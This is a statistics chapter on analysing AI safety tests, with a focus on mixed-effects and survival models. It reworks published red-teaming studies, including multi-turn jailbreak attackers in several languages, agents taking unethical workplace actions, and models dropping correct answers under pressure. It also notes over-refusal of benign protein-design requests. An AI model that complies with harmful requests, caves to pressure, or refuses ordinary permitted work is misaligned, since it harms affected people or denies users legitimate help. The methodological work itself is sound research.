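The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, summarizes the required strength in one number. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

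E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. Here RR is 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, so E is 2. To explain away the whole effect, a hidden confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 2 with both the defense and the attack's success, beyond what the easy and hard groups already capture. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger. The upper limit of the 95 percent interval is 0.96, which has an E-value of only about 1.3, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result statistically insignificant.

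The same reasoning helps with the change of attacker in Franco's study. Persuasive rewordings succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while repeated search succeeded 1.7 times as often. If the two models were equally safe, the newer attacker would have to be 18 times as effective as the older one at persuasion, but only 1.7 times as effective at search. A better attacker could plausibly account for the difference under search, but is much less likely to account for the difference under persuasion.

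## Mixed-effects models for repeated prompts, samples and models

Stratification works well with a few large groups. Many safety tests produce hundreds of small ones, because testers reword each prompt, sample several responses to each wording and repeat this on many models. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, and so do responses from the same model. Thousands of these responses may therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. A mixed-effects model is a regression that accounts for this similarity.

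### How many independent prompts

Suppose a tester writes 44 harmful behaviors in four wordings each, making 176 prompts. These amount to only 44 independent prompts if the model always treats the four wordings of a behavior alike, and to 176 if its outcomes on them are unrelated. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures where a test lies between these extremes. It is the correlation between the outcomes (1 or 0) of two prompts from the same group, here two wordings of the same behavior.

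With m prompts in each group, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. It arises in surveys because people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 176 prompts give about as much information as 70 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the grouping would report a standard error that is too small by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6.

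Repeated responses to a single prompt also form a group. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt at four temperatures with five random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choice of words. A judge labeled each of the 20 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model.

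Differences in temperature explain only part of this. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, the label still changed across the five seeds on 13 to 24 percent of prompts. Even at a temperature of zero, it changed on 5 to 12 percent, although some of those changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal instead of giving it a separate label, the average share of prompts with a change fell from 25 percent to 11.

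One response can therefore misrepresent a prompt, but most of the other 19 are redundant, since at least 72 percent of prompts got the same label every time. If only full compliance counts as a failure, Larsen's figures imply an average ρ of at least about 0.55. The design effect for 20 responses is then at least 11, and the 17,520 responses from each model are worth no more than about 1,500 independent ones. Drawing 20 responses per prompt instead of one would narrow the confidence interval for the compliance rate by at most 24 percent. Spending the same effort on 20 times as many prompts would narrow it by 78 percent. (Repeated responses are more valuable in a paired design.)

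These calculations assume that the tester wants to generalize beyond the prompts in the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. Repeated sampling can remove nearly all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy but not about generalized accuracy. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, notes that evaluators often average the scores without making clear which accuracy they mean.

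### The model, term by term

Suppose that a tester tries the safety reminder on many prompts and several models. Let p_ij be the probability that model j complies with prompt i, and let x be 1 with the reminder and 0 without it. A logistic mixed-effects model is

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = β₀ + β₁x + u_i + v_j + w_j x.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A compliance rate of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. β₀ is the log-odds for a typical prompt and model without the reminder, and β₁ is the reminder's average effect on the log-odds. If β₁ is −0.69, the reminder multiplies the odds of compliance by e^(−0.69), or about 0.5.

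The other three terms are random effects. The random intercept u_i is how much more readily models comply with prompt i than with a typical prompt, and v_j is how much more readily model j complies than a typical model. The term w_j is how much the reminder's effect on model j differs from the average effect. The analyst assumes that each set of random effects follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates its standard deviation (σ_u, σ_v or σ_w) from the data. A prompt with only three responses gets an estimate close to the average, because three responses are weak evidence that it is unusual.

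Leaving out u_i can make the standard error of a single model's average score too small. Mandujano Reyes simulated tests with 250 groups of 8 to 24 related questions, and the correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the groups. Leaving out u_i can also make the standard error of a difference between conditions that share the same prompts too large, because the analysis loses the precision gained by pairing. In the comparison of six models on exam questions, Mandujano Reyes first included a random intercept for the subject but not for the question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was about as large as without pairing. Adding the question intercept brought it close to the paired value.

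Leaving out v_j has similar consequences. The omission matters most when the condition is a property of the model, such as its vendor, because all of a model's responses then fall under the same condition.

Without w_j, the analysis assumes that the reminder changes the log-odds equally in every model. Suppose a tester draws 5,000 responses under each condition from six models, and the reminder halves the odds on average, with σ_w = 0.8. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio would be about 0.45 to 0.55 without w_j and about 0.26 to 0.96 with it. More prompts would hardly narrow the second interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only six models.

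An average effect can also describe every model in a study poorly. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), simulated users in distress talked to six models. In half of the matched conversations, the users also held delusional beliefs. The statistical model had random intercepts for the user's persona and the conversation, and one effect of delusion at each stage of distress, shared by all six models. At the most severe stage, delusion multiplied the odds that a model would direct the user to help by 1.62 × 0.39, or about 0.6. But three models, including GPT-5.5, intervened more often with delusional users, and the other three intervened less often. Six models are too few to estimate σ_w well, so the best remedy here is to report an effect for each model, as the paper also does.

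An analyst can add further terms, such as a random intercept for each behavior when a test contains several wordings of it, or a condition effect that varies by prompt.

### Clustered standard errors

A simpler way to handle grouped responses is to run an ordinary regression and correct its standard errors afterward. Miller recommended this for groups of related questions. If s_i is the score on question i, s̄ the average score and n the number of questions, the corrected variance of the average is

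SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Mandujano Reyes relates the covariance between scores in a group to a mixed-effects model. If each group has a random intercept with variance τ², the scores on any two questions in a group have covariance τ². With n_c questions in group c and n in total, these covariances add Σ n_c(n_c − 1)τ² / n² to the variance of the mean score. When every group has m questions, this multiplies the variance by the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is τ² divided by the total variance of a score.

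Clustered standard errors and mixed-effects models can disagree when some groups are much more uniform than others, because a clustered standard error takes the correlations directly from the data, while a mixed-effects model uses one τ² for every group. But a clustered standard error does not estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from models, an estimate that Keller and colleagues count among the main benefits of mixed-effects models. It also becomes unreliable with few groups, and the analyst has to choose the right ones, since grouping responses by prompt does not correct for the similarity of responses from the same model.

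### Odds ratios within prompts and on average

A mixed-effects logistic regression estimates a conditional odds ratio, which compares the conditions on the same prompt and model. An ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors estimates a marginal odds ratio, which compares the conditions' average rates. The marginal ratio is closer to 1 even when nothing confounds the comparison.

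Suppose that a condition doubles the odds of compliance on each of three prompts:

| | Condition A | Condition B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 2 |
| Prompt 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 2 |
| Prompt 3 | 95% | 97.4% | 2 |
| Average | 50% | 57.9% | 1.37 |

The odds ratio for the averages is only 1.37, because the first and third prompts have rates near 0 and 100 percent, where doubling the odds changes the rate very little. For a random intercept with standard deviation σ, a standard approximation is

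marginal log odds ratio ≈ conditional log odds ratio / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

With σ = 2, a conditional odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a marginal odds ratio of about 1.6. Both are correct, but one study's conditional ratio and another's marginal ratio are not directly comparable.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the same model accessed through OpenAI's programming interface. On 203 safety questions, with web search off, the website answered 85.9 percent correctly and the programming interface 88.5 percent. A mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each question gave an odds ratio of 0.53, from which Encarnación and colleagues concluded that the website was roughly half as likely to be correct on the same prompt. But 0.53 is a ratio of odds, and the website's probability of a correct answer was 97 percent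 of the programming interface's. The marginal odds ratio was 0.79. By the approximation above, the difference between 0.53 and 0.79 implies a σ of about 4, which means that for most questions, the AI model is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

An analyst can avoid this confusion by using the fitted model to predict the average compliance rate under each condition and reporting both rates with the odds ratio.

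### From 194,400 trials to 30 differences

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, tested whether models take harmful actions more often when the request is not in English. They wrote 108 unethical workplace requests in Portuguese, such as one to exclude women from a list of job candidates, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request had a plain version and five that added a sentence of social pressure. They ran each request under two system prompts, an "ethical" one that told the model to refuse harmful requests and a neutral one that did not. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether a tool call carried out the harmful request.

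This design produced 60 trials per request and 194,400 in total across 30 models. For the main analysis, Bonás and colleagues reduced these to one number per model for each language and system prompt: the difference between the model's harmful-action rate in that language and its rate in English. They applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The p-values in the table are Holm-corrected for testing four languages.

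| Compared with English | Ethical prompt: models higher / lower / tied | p | Neutral prompt: models higher / lower / tied | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 / 4 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 / 6 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 0.37 | 22 / 4 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | 0.46 | 19 / 7 / 4 | 0.16 |

Using one language difference per model prevents a few models from dominating the result. Under the ethical prompt, the harmful-action rate across all trials was about 3.0 percent in Mandarin and 1.4 percent in English. With tens of thousands of trials, a test that treated them as independent would show a clear language effect. But more models did better in Mandarin than did worse. When Bonás and colleagues left out two Llama models that had some missing outcomes, the average rate was 0.2 percentage points lower in Mandarin than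 in English. The Hindi result still held when they left out the same models, but the average gap fell from about 4 points to 2. One of the omitted models, Llama 3.1 8B, took harmful actions in 1 percent of English trials and 40 percent of Hindi ones.

The 30 differences are still not fully independent. Eight of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may share training data and methods. All 30 received the same 108 requests, so a poor Hindi translation could shift every model's difference in the same direction. Nobody systematically reviewed the translations. The Hindi result under the neutral prompt depends on a handful of requests, since its p-value rises to 0.08 on a subset of 102. A mixed-effects model could address this by letting the language effect vary by request as well as by model.

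Bonás and colleagues also ran a logistic regression with a separate fixed intercept for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in any of their trials, which causes a problem called separation. Lowering the intercept for such a model always improves the fit, so the best estimate is minus infinity. Bonás and colleagues dropped these three models, which left 174,928 trials from 27 models, so the odds ratios describe only models that sometimes took harmful actions. Random intercepts would have allowed them to keep the three, because assuming that all the models' intercepts come from a shared distribution would keep the estimates finite.

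Correlation between trials also weakens the evidence from finding zero harmful actions in 6,480 trials. If the trials were independent, this result would rule out a harmful-action rate above 0.05 percent. If all 60 versions of each request always had the same outcome, it would rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

The regression, with standard errors clustered by model, gave an odds ratio of 2.7 for Hindi compared with English (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 4.6). For Portuguese the odds ratio was 1.2 (0.8 to 1.9), although the paired test had found a difference under the ethical prompt. The regression combines both system prompts and gives more weight to models that often act harmfully, while the paired test measures how consistently models differ between languages. Bonás and colleagues base their claims about language on the paired test and note that intervals from 27 clusters are only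 approximate.

The system prompt had the largest effect in the regression. Replacing the ethical prompt with the neutral one multiplied the odds of harmful action within a model by 11.5. The overall rate rose fivefold, from 2.8 to 13.6 percent, for a marginal odds ratio of only 5.6.

### One odds ratio, two intervals

The choice of groups can matter more than the number of responses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 models and collected five responses to each request from each model. The requests came in 47 sets of three that described the same task but involved a benign protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one with clear potential for misuse. In the main regression, which covered 12,684 responses from 18 models, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the other 14.

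The 95 percent interval ran from 14.6 to 30.3 with standard errors clustered by prompt, and from 5.7 to 77.6 with clustering by model, which is 3.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. Because each model has only one vendor, the relevant sample size is 18, and adding prompts cannot make up for having few models. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question." They also fitted a Bayesian model with random intercepts for prompts and models, in which the variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts.

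Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats Anthropic's four models as independent. Of their refusals, 99.8 percent cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues suspect a filter outside the models. If all four share a filter, they are closer to one observation than to four. The results are good evidence that these four models refused more than most others in the test, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's future models. Some of the difference is over-refusal, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of the benign requests.

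Weidener and colleagues gave an intraclass correlation of 0.022 for prompts as a reason not to use a full mixed-effects model in the main analysis. Whether 0.022 is small depends on its scale. On the log-odds scale, the randomness of individual responses has a fixed variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The between-prompt variance that Weidener and colleagues report alongside the correlation is 0.405, which would give

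0.405 / (0.405 + 3.29) = 0.11,

five times the stated value. They describe 0.022 as a share of "total outcome variance," so it probably refers to the recorded ones and zeros. A low value is plausible on that scale, because 12 of the 18 models refused either more than 90 percent or less than 10 percent of the time, which left the prompts little room to make a difference.

The design effect uses the correlation between recorded outcomes, which is only 0.022 for responses to the same prompt. But each prompt received 90 responses, so the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.022, or about 3. Grouping by model has a much larger effect. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two responses from the same model. With about 705 responses per model, the design effect is more than 400. For estimating how often models of this kind refuse such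 requests, the 12,684 responses give about as much information as 30 independent ones.

### When there are few models

Software for mixed-effects models can also fail without an obvious warning. When groups are few or only weakly related, the best-fitting standard deviation for a random effect may be exactly zero. Mandujano Reyes found this in simulated data that did contain groups, where the fitted model became an ordinary regression with no group effects. An analyst who trusted such a fit would report intervals that are too narrow.

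A Bayesian hierarchical model reduces this problem by adding a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including σ_u, σ_v and σ_w. The prior describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The analysis then averages over all plausible values of σ_w instead of estimating it as zero. Priors also solve separation, because they make an infinitely low intercept implausible. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated grading of short answers, re-estimated its most detailed model this way to avoid overconfidence from few studies.

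The UK's AI Security Institute has built a software package, HiBayES, for such analyses. It handles question-and-answer benchmarks and tests of agents, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and lets the analyst compare statistical models with different terms. Keller and colleagues compare generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model above, with the simple averages that most evaluators report. Their approach also estimates the difficulty of each question, which can help a tester find prompts that every AI model refuses and that therefore contribute little to a comparison.

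With three models, the data contain almost no information about σ_w, so the interval for the average effect depends heavily on the prior on σ_w. An analyst should repeat the calculation with a wider and a narrower prior. If the conclusion changes, the analyst should report the effect on each model separately.

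## Survival models: how many attempts until the model fails

An attack success rate with a budget of 50 attempts counts a prompt the same whether the model first complied on attempt 2 or attempt 49. Comparing two such rates therefore ignores how quickly each model failed. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study the time until death or relapse, keeps this information by using the number of attempts until the model fails as the outcome.

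### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the attempt on which the model first complies with a prompt. The survival function is the probability that it has not complied after t attempts:

S(t) = P(T > t).

The hazard is the probability that it complies on attempt t, given that it has not complied before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

To survive t attempts, the model has to survive each one in turn, so

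S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)].

The attack success rate with a budget of t attempts is 1 − S(t). If attempts on a prompt are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the hazard is p at every attempt, and 1 − S(t) is the repeated-attempt formula from the second section. When an attacker learns from earlier refusals, the hazard changes from one attempt to the next. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, propose T as a safety measure partly because it still makes sense when this happens.

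A tester usually stops before every prompt has produced a harmful response. If the model has refused a prompt ten times when the budget runs out, the tester knows only that T is greater than 10. Statisticians call this observation censored. Censoring is very common in safety tests because, as Davidov and colleagues point out, a harmful response with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in ten attempts.

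### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Suppose a tester tries ten prompts up to four times each, stopping on a prompt once it works. After the second attempt, the provider suspends the account used for two of the prompts, so those two are censored early.

| Attempt | Prompts still in the test | First successes | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
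| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 70% |

The survival column uses the estimator that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. If n_k prompts are still in the test at attempt k and d_k of them succeed for the first time, the survival estimate at attempt t is the product of (1 − d_k / n_k) over all attempts k up to t.

Six of the ten prompts worked. Counting the two suspended prompts as refusals would give an attack success rate of 60 percent, and dropping them would give 75 percent. Two of the four prompts that stayed in the test after the second attempt went on to work. Assuming the same rate for the suspended prompts gives a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 70 percent. With only ten prompts, the 95 percent interval runs from 38 to 95 percent.

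The assumption fails if the reason for stopping is related to how close the model was to complying. If a tester abandons prompts that look hopeless, the remaining prompts are easier, and the estimated attack success rate will be too high. Davidov and colleagues therefore allow the number of attempts to depend on the prompt but not on the responses. Stopping every prompt after the same number of attempts also avoids this bias.

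The table gives an attack success rate for every budget up to four, although the tester stopped at the first success. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the whole curve by adding up these rates, and calls the sum Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Here it is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.85. Dividing by four gives 46 percent, the average attack success rate over budgets of one to four. Two models with the same rate at the largest budget can have very different sums if one fails sooner.

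Time can also be measured in conversation turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) estimated survival over dialogues of up to ten turns and defined failure as the first turn that scored below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. Such a curve is little evidence of how a model behaves in longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B responded safely on one prompt 46 percent of the time at turn 11 and 28 percent of the time at turn 101.

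Survival curves also don't show what happens after the first failure. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. At least one response was unsafe in 72 percent of the conversations, but the last response was unsafe in 53 percent. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second response, 495 had a safe third one. Time to first failure is therefore a suitable outcome for claims about harm that a single answer can do, but not for claims about how conversations end.

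### The Cox model, one harmful goal at a time

The Cox model, which David Cox introduced in 1972, compares hazards between conditions. In the version stratified by harmful goal, the hazard for goal i at attempt t is

h_i(t | x) = h_i0(t) × e^(βx),

where x is, for instance, 1 for Bengali and 0 for English. The baseline hazard h_i0(t) can have any shape and can be different for every goal. The hazard ratio e^β is the same for all goals and all attempts.

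The survival model does not estimate the baseline hazards. Whenever an attack succeeds, it calculates the probability that this condition would be the next to fail among those still unbroken for that goal. That probability is HR / (1 + HR) if Bengali fails while English is still unbroken, and 1 / (1 + HR) if English fails first, where HR is the hazard ratio. The estimate of HR is the value that makes the whole record of failures most likely.

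Suppose a tester runs each of 50 goals once in Bengali and once in English. The model fails sooner in Bengali on 18 goals and sooner in English on 12. It fails at the same attempt in both languages on 10 goals and never fails on the other 10. Without the ties, the estimated hazard ratio is 18 / 12 = 1.5. Like McNemar's test, the calculation compares each goal only with itself.

### A doubled risk that looks like a reduced one

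Leaving out the stratification can produce a badly misleading hazard ratio, even if every condition received the same prompts. Suppose half the prompts are weak, with each attempt succeeding with probability 0.4, and half are resistant, with probability 0.02. Suppose also that a condition doubles both probabilities, to 0.8 and 0.04.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled hazard without the condition | 0.210 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
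| Pooled hazard with the condition | 0.420 | 0.171 | 0.072 |
| Pooled hazard ratio | 2.0 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Weak prompts among those left, without the condition | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| Weak prompts among those left, with the condition | 50% | 17% | 4% |

The condition doubles the risk on every prompt at every attempt, yet by the third attempt it appears to protect the model. This happens because the condition makes weak prompts succeed, and so leave the test, sooner. Weak prompts make up 4 percent of the prompts left at the third attempt with the condition, compared with 27 percent without it. Surviving two attempts depends on both the condition and the prompt, so it is a collider, and the hazard at the third attempt is calculated only from the prompts that survived.

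A pooled Cox model fitted to all three attempts would report a single hazard ratio of about 1.5 or 1.6. With more attempts, the ratio would be lower. A model stratified by prompt compares weak prompts with weak ones and resistant prompts with resistant ones, so it can recover the ratio of 2.0.

Miguel Hernán criticized hazard ratios for this reason in 2010. His example was a randomized trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. This could mean that the therapy became protective, or that it had already harmed the most susceptible women in the treated group.

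In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) think that many researchers have taken this criticism too far. They simulated trials in which an unmeasured susceptibility made some people more likely to have the event. A susceptibility that multiplied the hazard by five or less shrank the logarithm of the overall hazard ratio by less than 20 percent. Large biases required a factor of 15 or more, which epidemiological studies almost never report. The bias was smaller when few people had the event. They also note that the interval for the late hazard ratio in the hormone trial, 0.42 to 1.14, included 1, which means no effect.

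That reassurance doesn't apply to tests of language models. The weak prompts in the example are 20 times as likely to succeed as the resistant ones, and such gaps are realistic. Most prompts in Larsen's study got the same verdict every time, so many probably have a success probability close to 0 or 1. Failures are also common in attack studies. Unlike a medical researcher, however, an evaluator can test the same prompt under both conditions and stratify by it.

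In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) recommend comparing survival curves instead of hazard ratios. In the example, the attack success rates without and with the condition are 21 and 42 percent after one attempt, 34 and 52 percent after two, and 42 and 55 percent after three. The rate is higher with the condition at every number of attempts. The gap after three attempts, 13 points, is the average of the gaps for weak prompts (21 points) and resistant ones (6 points). A pooled hazard ratio need not be an average of the ratios for individual prompts, and at the third attempt it is lower than the ratio for every prompt in the test.

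Statisticians still disagree about whether a hazard ratio can have a causal interpretation, as Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) note in *How to interpret hazard ratios*. For model tests, the practical solution is to report both a stratified hazard ratio for the effect on a given prompt and attack success rates over a range of budgets.

### Ties and changing hazard ratios

The Cox model treats time as continuous, so it assumes that no two failures happen at the same time. But attempts are whole numbers, so ties are common. In the example, the model failed at the same attempt in English and Bengali on ten of the 50 goals. Cox's exact method for discrete times ignores these ties and gives a ratio of 18 / 12 = 1.5. Breslow's approximation counts each tie as a failure in both languages and gives 28 / 22 = 1.27.

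Breslow's method estimates a ratio of probabilities, while the exact method estimates a ratio of odds, which *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation* calls the discrete-time equivalent of the hazard ratio. If a resistant prompt's failure probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the odds ratio is 2.04, so the two measures nearly agree. If a weak prompt's probability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the odds ratio is 6. A condition can therefore have a constant effect across prompts on one scale and a very uneven effect on the other. Studies with many early failures should report how they handled ties.

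Another solution is to model discrete time directly. The analyst creates one row of data for each attempt made before the first success, including the successful one, and fits a logistic regression:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx.

Each attempt number has its own intercept α_t, and e^β is an odds ratio. Random intercepts for prompts can take the place of stratification.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used such a regression in an experiment modeled on the marshmallow test, which measures whether children can wait for a larger treat. In each of 84,540 runs, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The results show how much a hazard can vary, although giving up the larger reward isn't harmful. About 6 percent of agents took the small reward at the first step, while the overall figures imply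 an average hazard of roughly 0.7 percent at later steps. The agents may have become more patient, or the impatient ones may have already taken the small reward.

The shape of the hazard also differed between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard, and Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable both early and late. The hazard ratio between Gemini and Llama therefore changes over the steps, and a single ratio would not accurately describe either the early or the late ones. The main regression by Bogdanov and colleagues gives all eight models the same set of step intercepts, so it cannot represent these differences.

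The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning the hazard ratio is constant over time. This assumption would fail for a defense that blocks an attacker's first few ideas but not later ones. An analyst can test it with Schoenfeld residuals, which measure, at each failure, the difference between the failing case's covariates and the values the model predicts. A trend in these residuals over time suggests that the hazard ratio is changing. If it changes, the single estimate is an average that depends on how many attempts the tester allowed.

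### Accelerated failure time models

An accelerated failure time model describes how a condition stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of how it multiplies the hazard. It has the form

log T = μ + βx + σε,

where ε is random variation from a chosen distribution. The acceleration factor e^β multiplies every typical survival time. With a factor of 0.5, a conversation that would have lasted eight turns before the model failed lasts four.

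In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) compared these models with Cox models. They asked nine language models 700 questions in 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then put pressure on the model with up to eight follow-up messages, for example by claiming that most people disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one were censored after eight turns. The study therefore measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer, and a model that does so may still comply with harmful requests. Keeping only correct first answers also gave weaker models an easier set of questions.

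Li and colleagues' main explanatory variable was drift, the distance in meaning between messages. A large jump from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard of failure (a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o). The effect of these jumps changed over the conversation, which violates the proportional hazards assumption. They concluded that accelerated failure time models suit this kind of failure better.

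| Model | Concordance | Prediction error, average | Prediction error, turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.446 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal accelerated failure time | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

Concordance, the share of pairs of conversations that a model puts in the right order of failure, hardly differed. The advantage was in prediction error, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

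These prediction errors are hard to trust. The Cox model's error of 0.446 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting a 50 percent chance of survival for every conversation. An error of 0.000 would mean perfect predictions. Either the calculation mishandled censored conversations or some models' inputs included information about how long a conversation would last.

The Weibull accelerated failure time model also assumes proportional hazards, so avoiding that assumption can't explain its better score. Its hazard is proportional to t^(k−1) / λ^k, where λ sets the time scale and k the shape, so a condition that multiplies λ by c multiplies the hazard by c^(−k) at every t.

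Li and colleagues also report that cumulative drift, the total over all turns so far, protects a model against failure, with an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But longer conversations have more turns in which to accumulate drift. If the accelerated failure time models used totals up to the failure, long survival would have caused the high drift, rather than the reverse. The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, and its estimate is also protective. Elsewhere, however, Li and colleagues describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as the high-risk group, with a median survival of only 4.2 turns.

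The fitted model may still be useful as an alarm, though predicting failures well is not evidence about what causes them. In held-out data, it gave a warning before the failure in 76 percent of conversations that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and a false warning in 19 percent of those that did not.

### The STING study in seven languages

Talokar and colleagues applied survival analysis to harmful compliance. Their framework, STING, tests agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. An automated attacker uses one strategy to pursue a harmful task over a conversation of up to ten turns. If the attack doesn't succeed, the attacker tries another strategy, up to ten in all, and stops at the first success. The model's time to failure is the number of strategies tried.

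The tasks were 44 harmful behaviors from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, in four wordings each. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash received all 176 prompts in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 received them only in English. Success meant that a judge model decided the agent had completed every step of the plan. Separately, the AgentHarm Score measured how much of the task the agent carried out, using fixed checks such as whether it called the right tools.

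In English, most models had a much higher AgentHarm Score with STING than with a single direct request. The score rose from 35 to 73 percent for Qwen3-Next and from 16 to 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by only 5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the gains may come from repetition, because STING's score was the best of up to ten conversations, while the direct request was tried once.

Talokar and colleagues compared the languages using a Cox model stratified by harmful intent. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the hazard ratio relative to English. A ratio above 1 means the attack succeeded sooner than in English.

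| | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, before any correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash failed sooner in three languages, and Qwen3-Next failed later in two. Urdu and Telugu, the languages with the least training data, were not consistently the weakest, although earlier studies of chatbots had found that attacks worked better in such languages.

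After ten strategies, attacks on Qwen3-Next had succeeded on 85 percent of prompts in English and 80 percent in Telugu. Although these final rates are close, attacks in Telugu took noticeably longer to succeed, with an interval centered on a hazard ratio of about 0.57.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the 176 prompts as independent. Stratification does not remove a language effect shared by all four wordings of a behavior, such as the effect of a badly translated tool. With only 44 independent comparisons, the intervals would be twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, and Telugu on Qwen3-Next would be the only clear difference, with an interval of about 0.34 to 0.96.

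### How well STING isolates language

Using the same English strategies in every language prevents any language from getting better plans by chance, but it could have favored English if plans written in English work best for English prompts. Talokar and colleagues checked this by generating strategies in French, Hindi and Telugu for two of the models. The AgentHarm Scores changed by at most 2.2 points.

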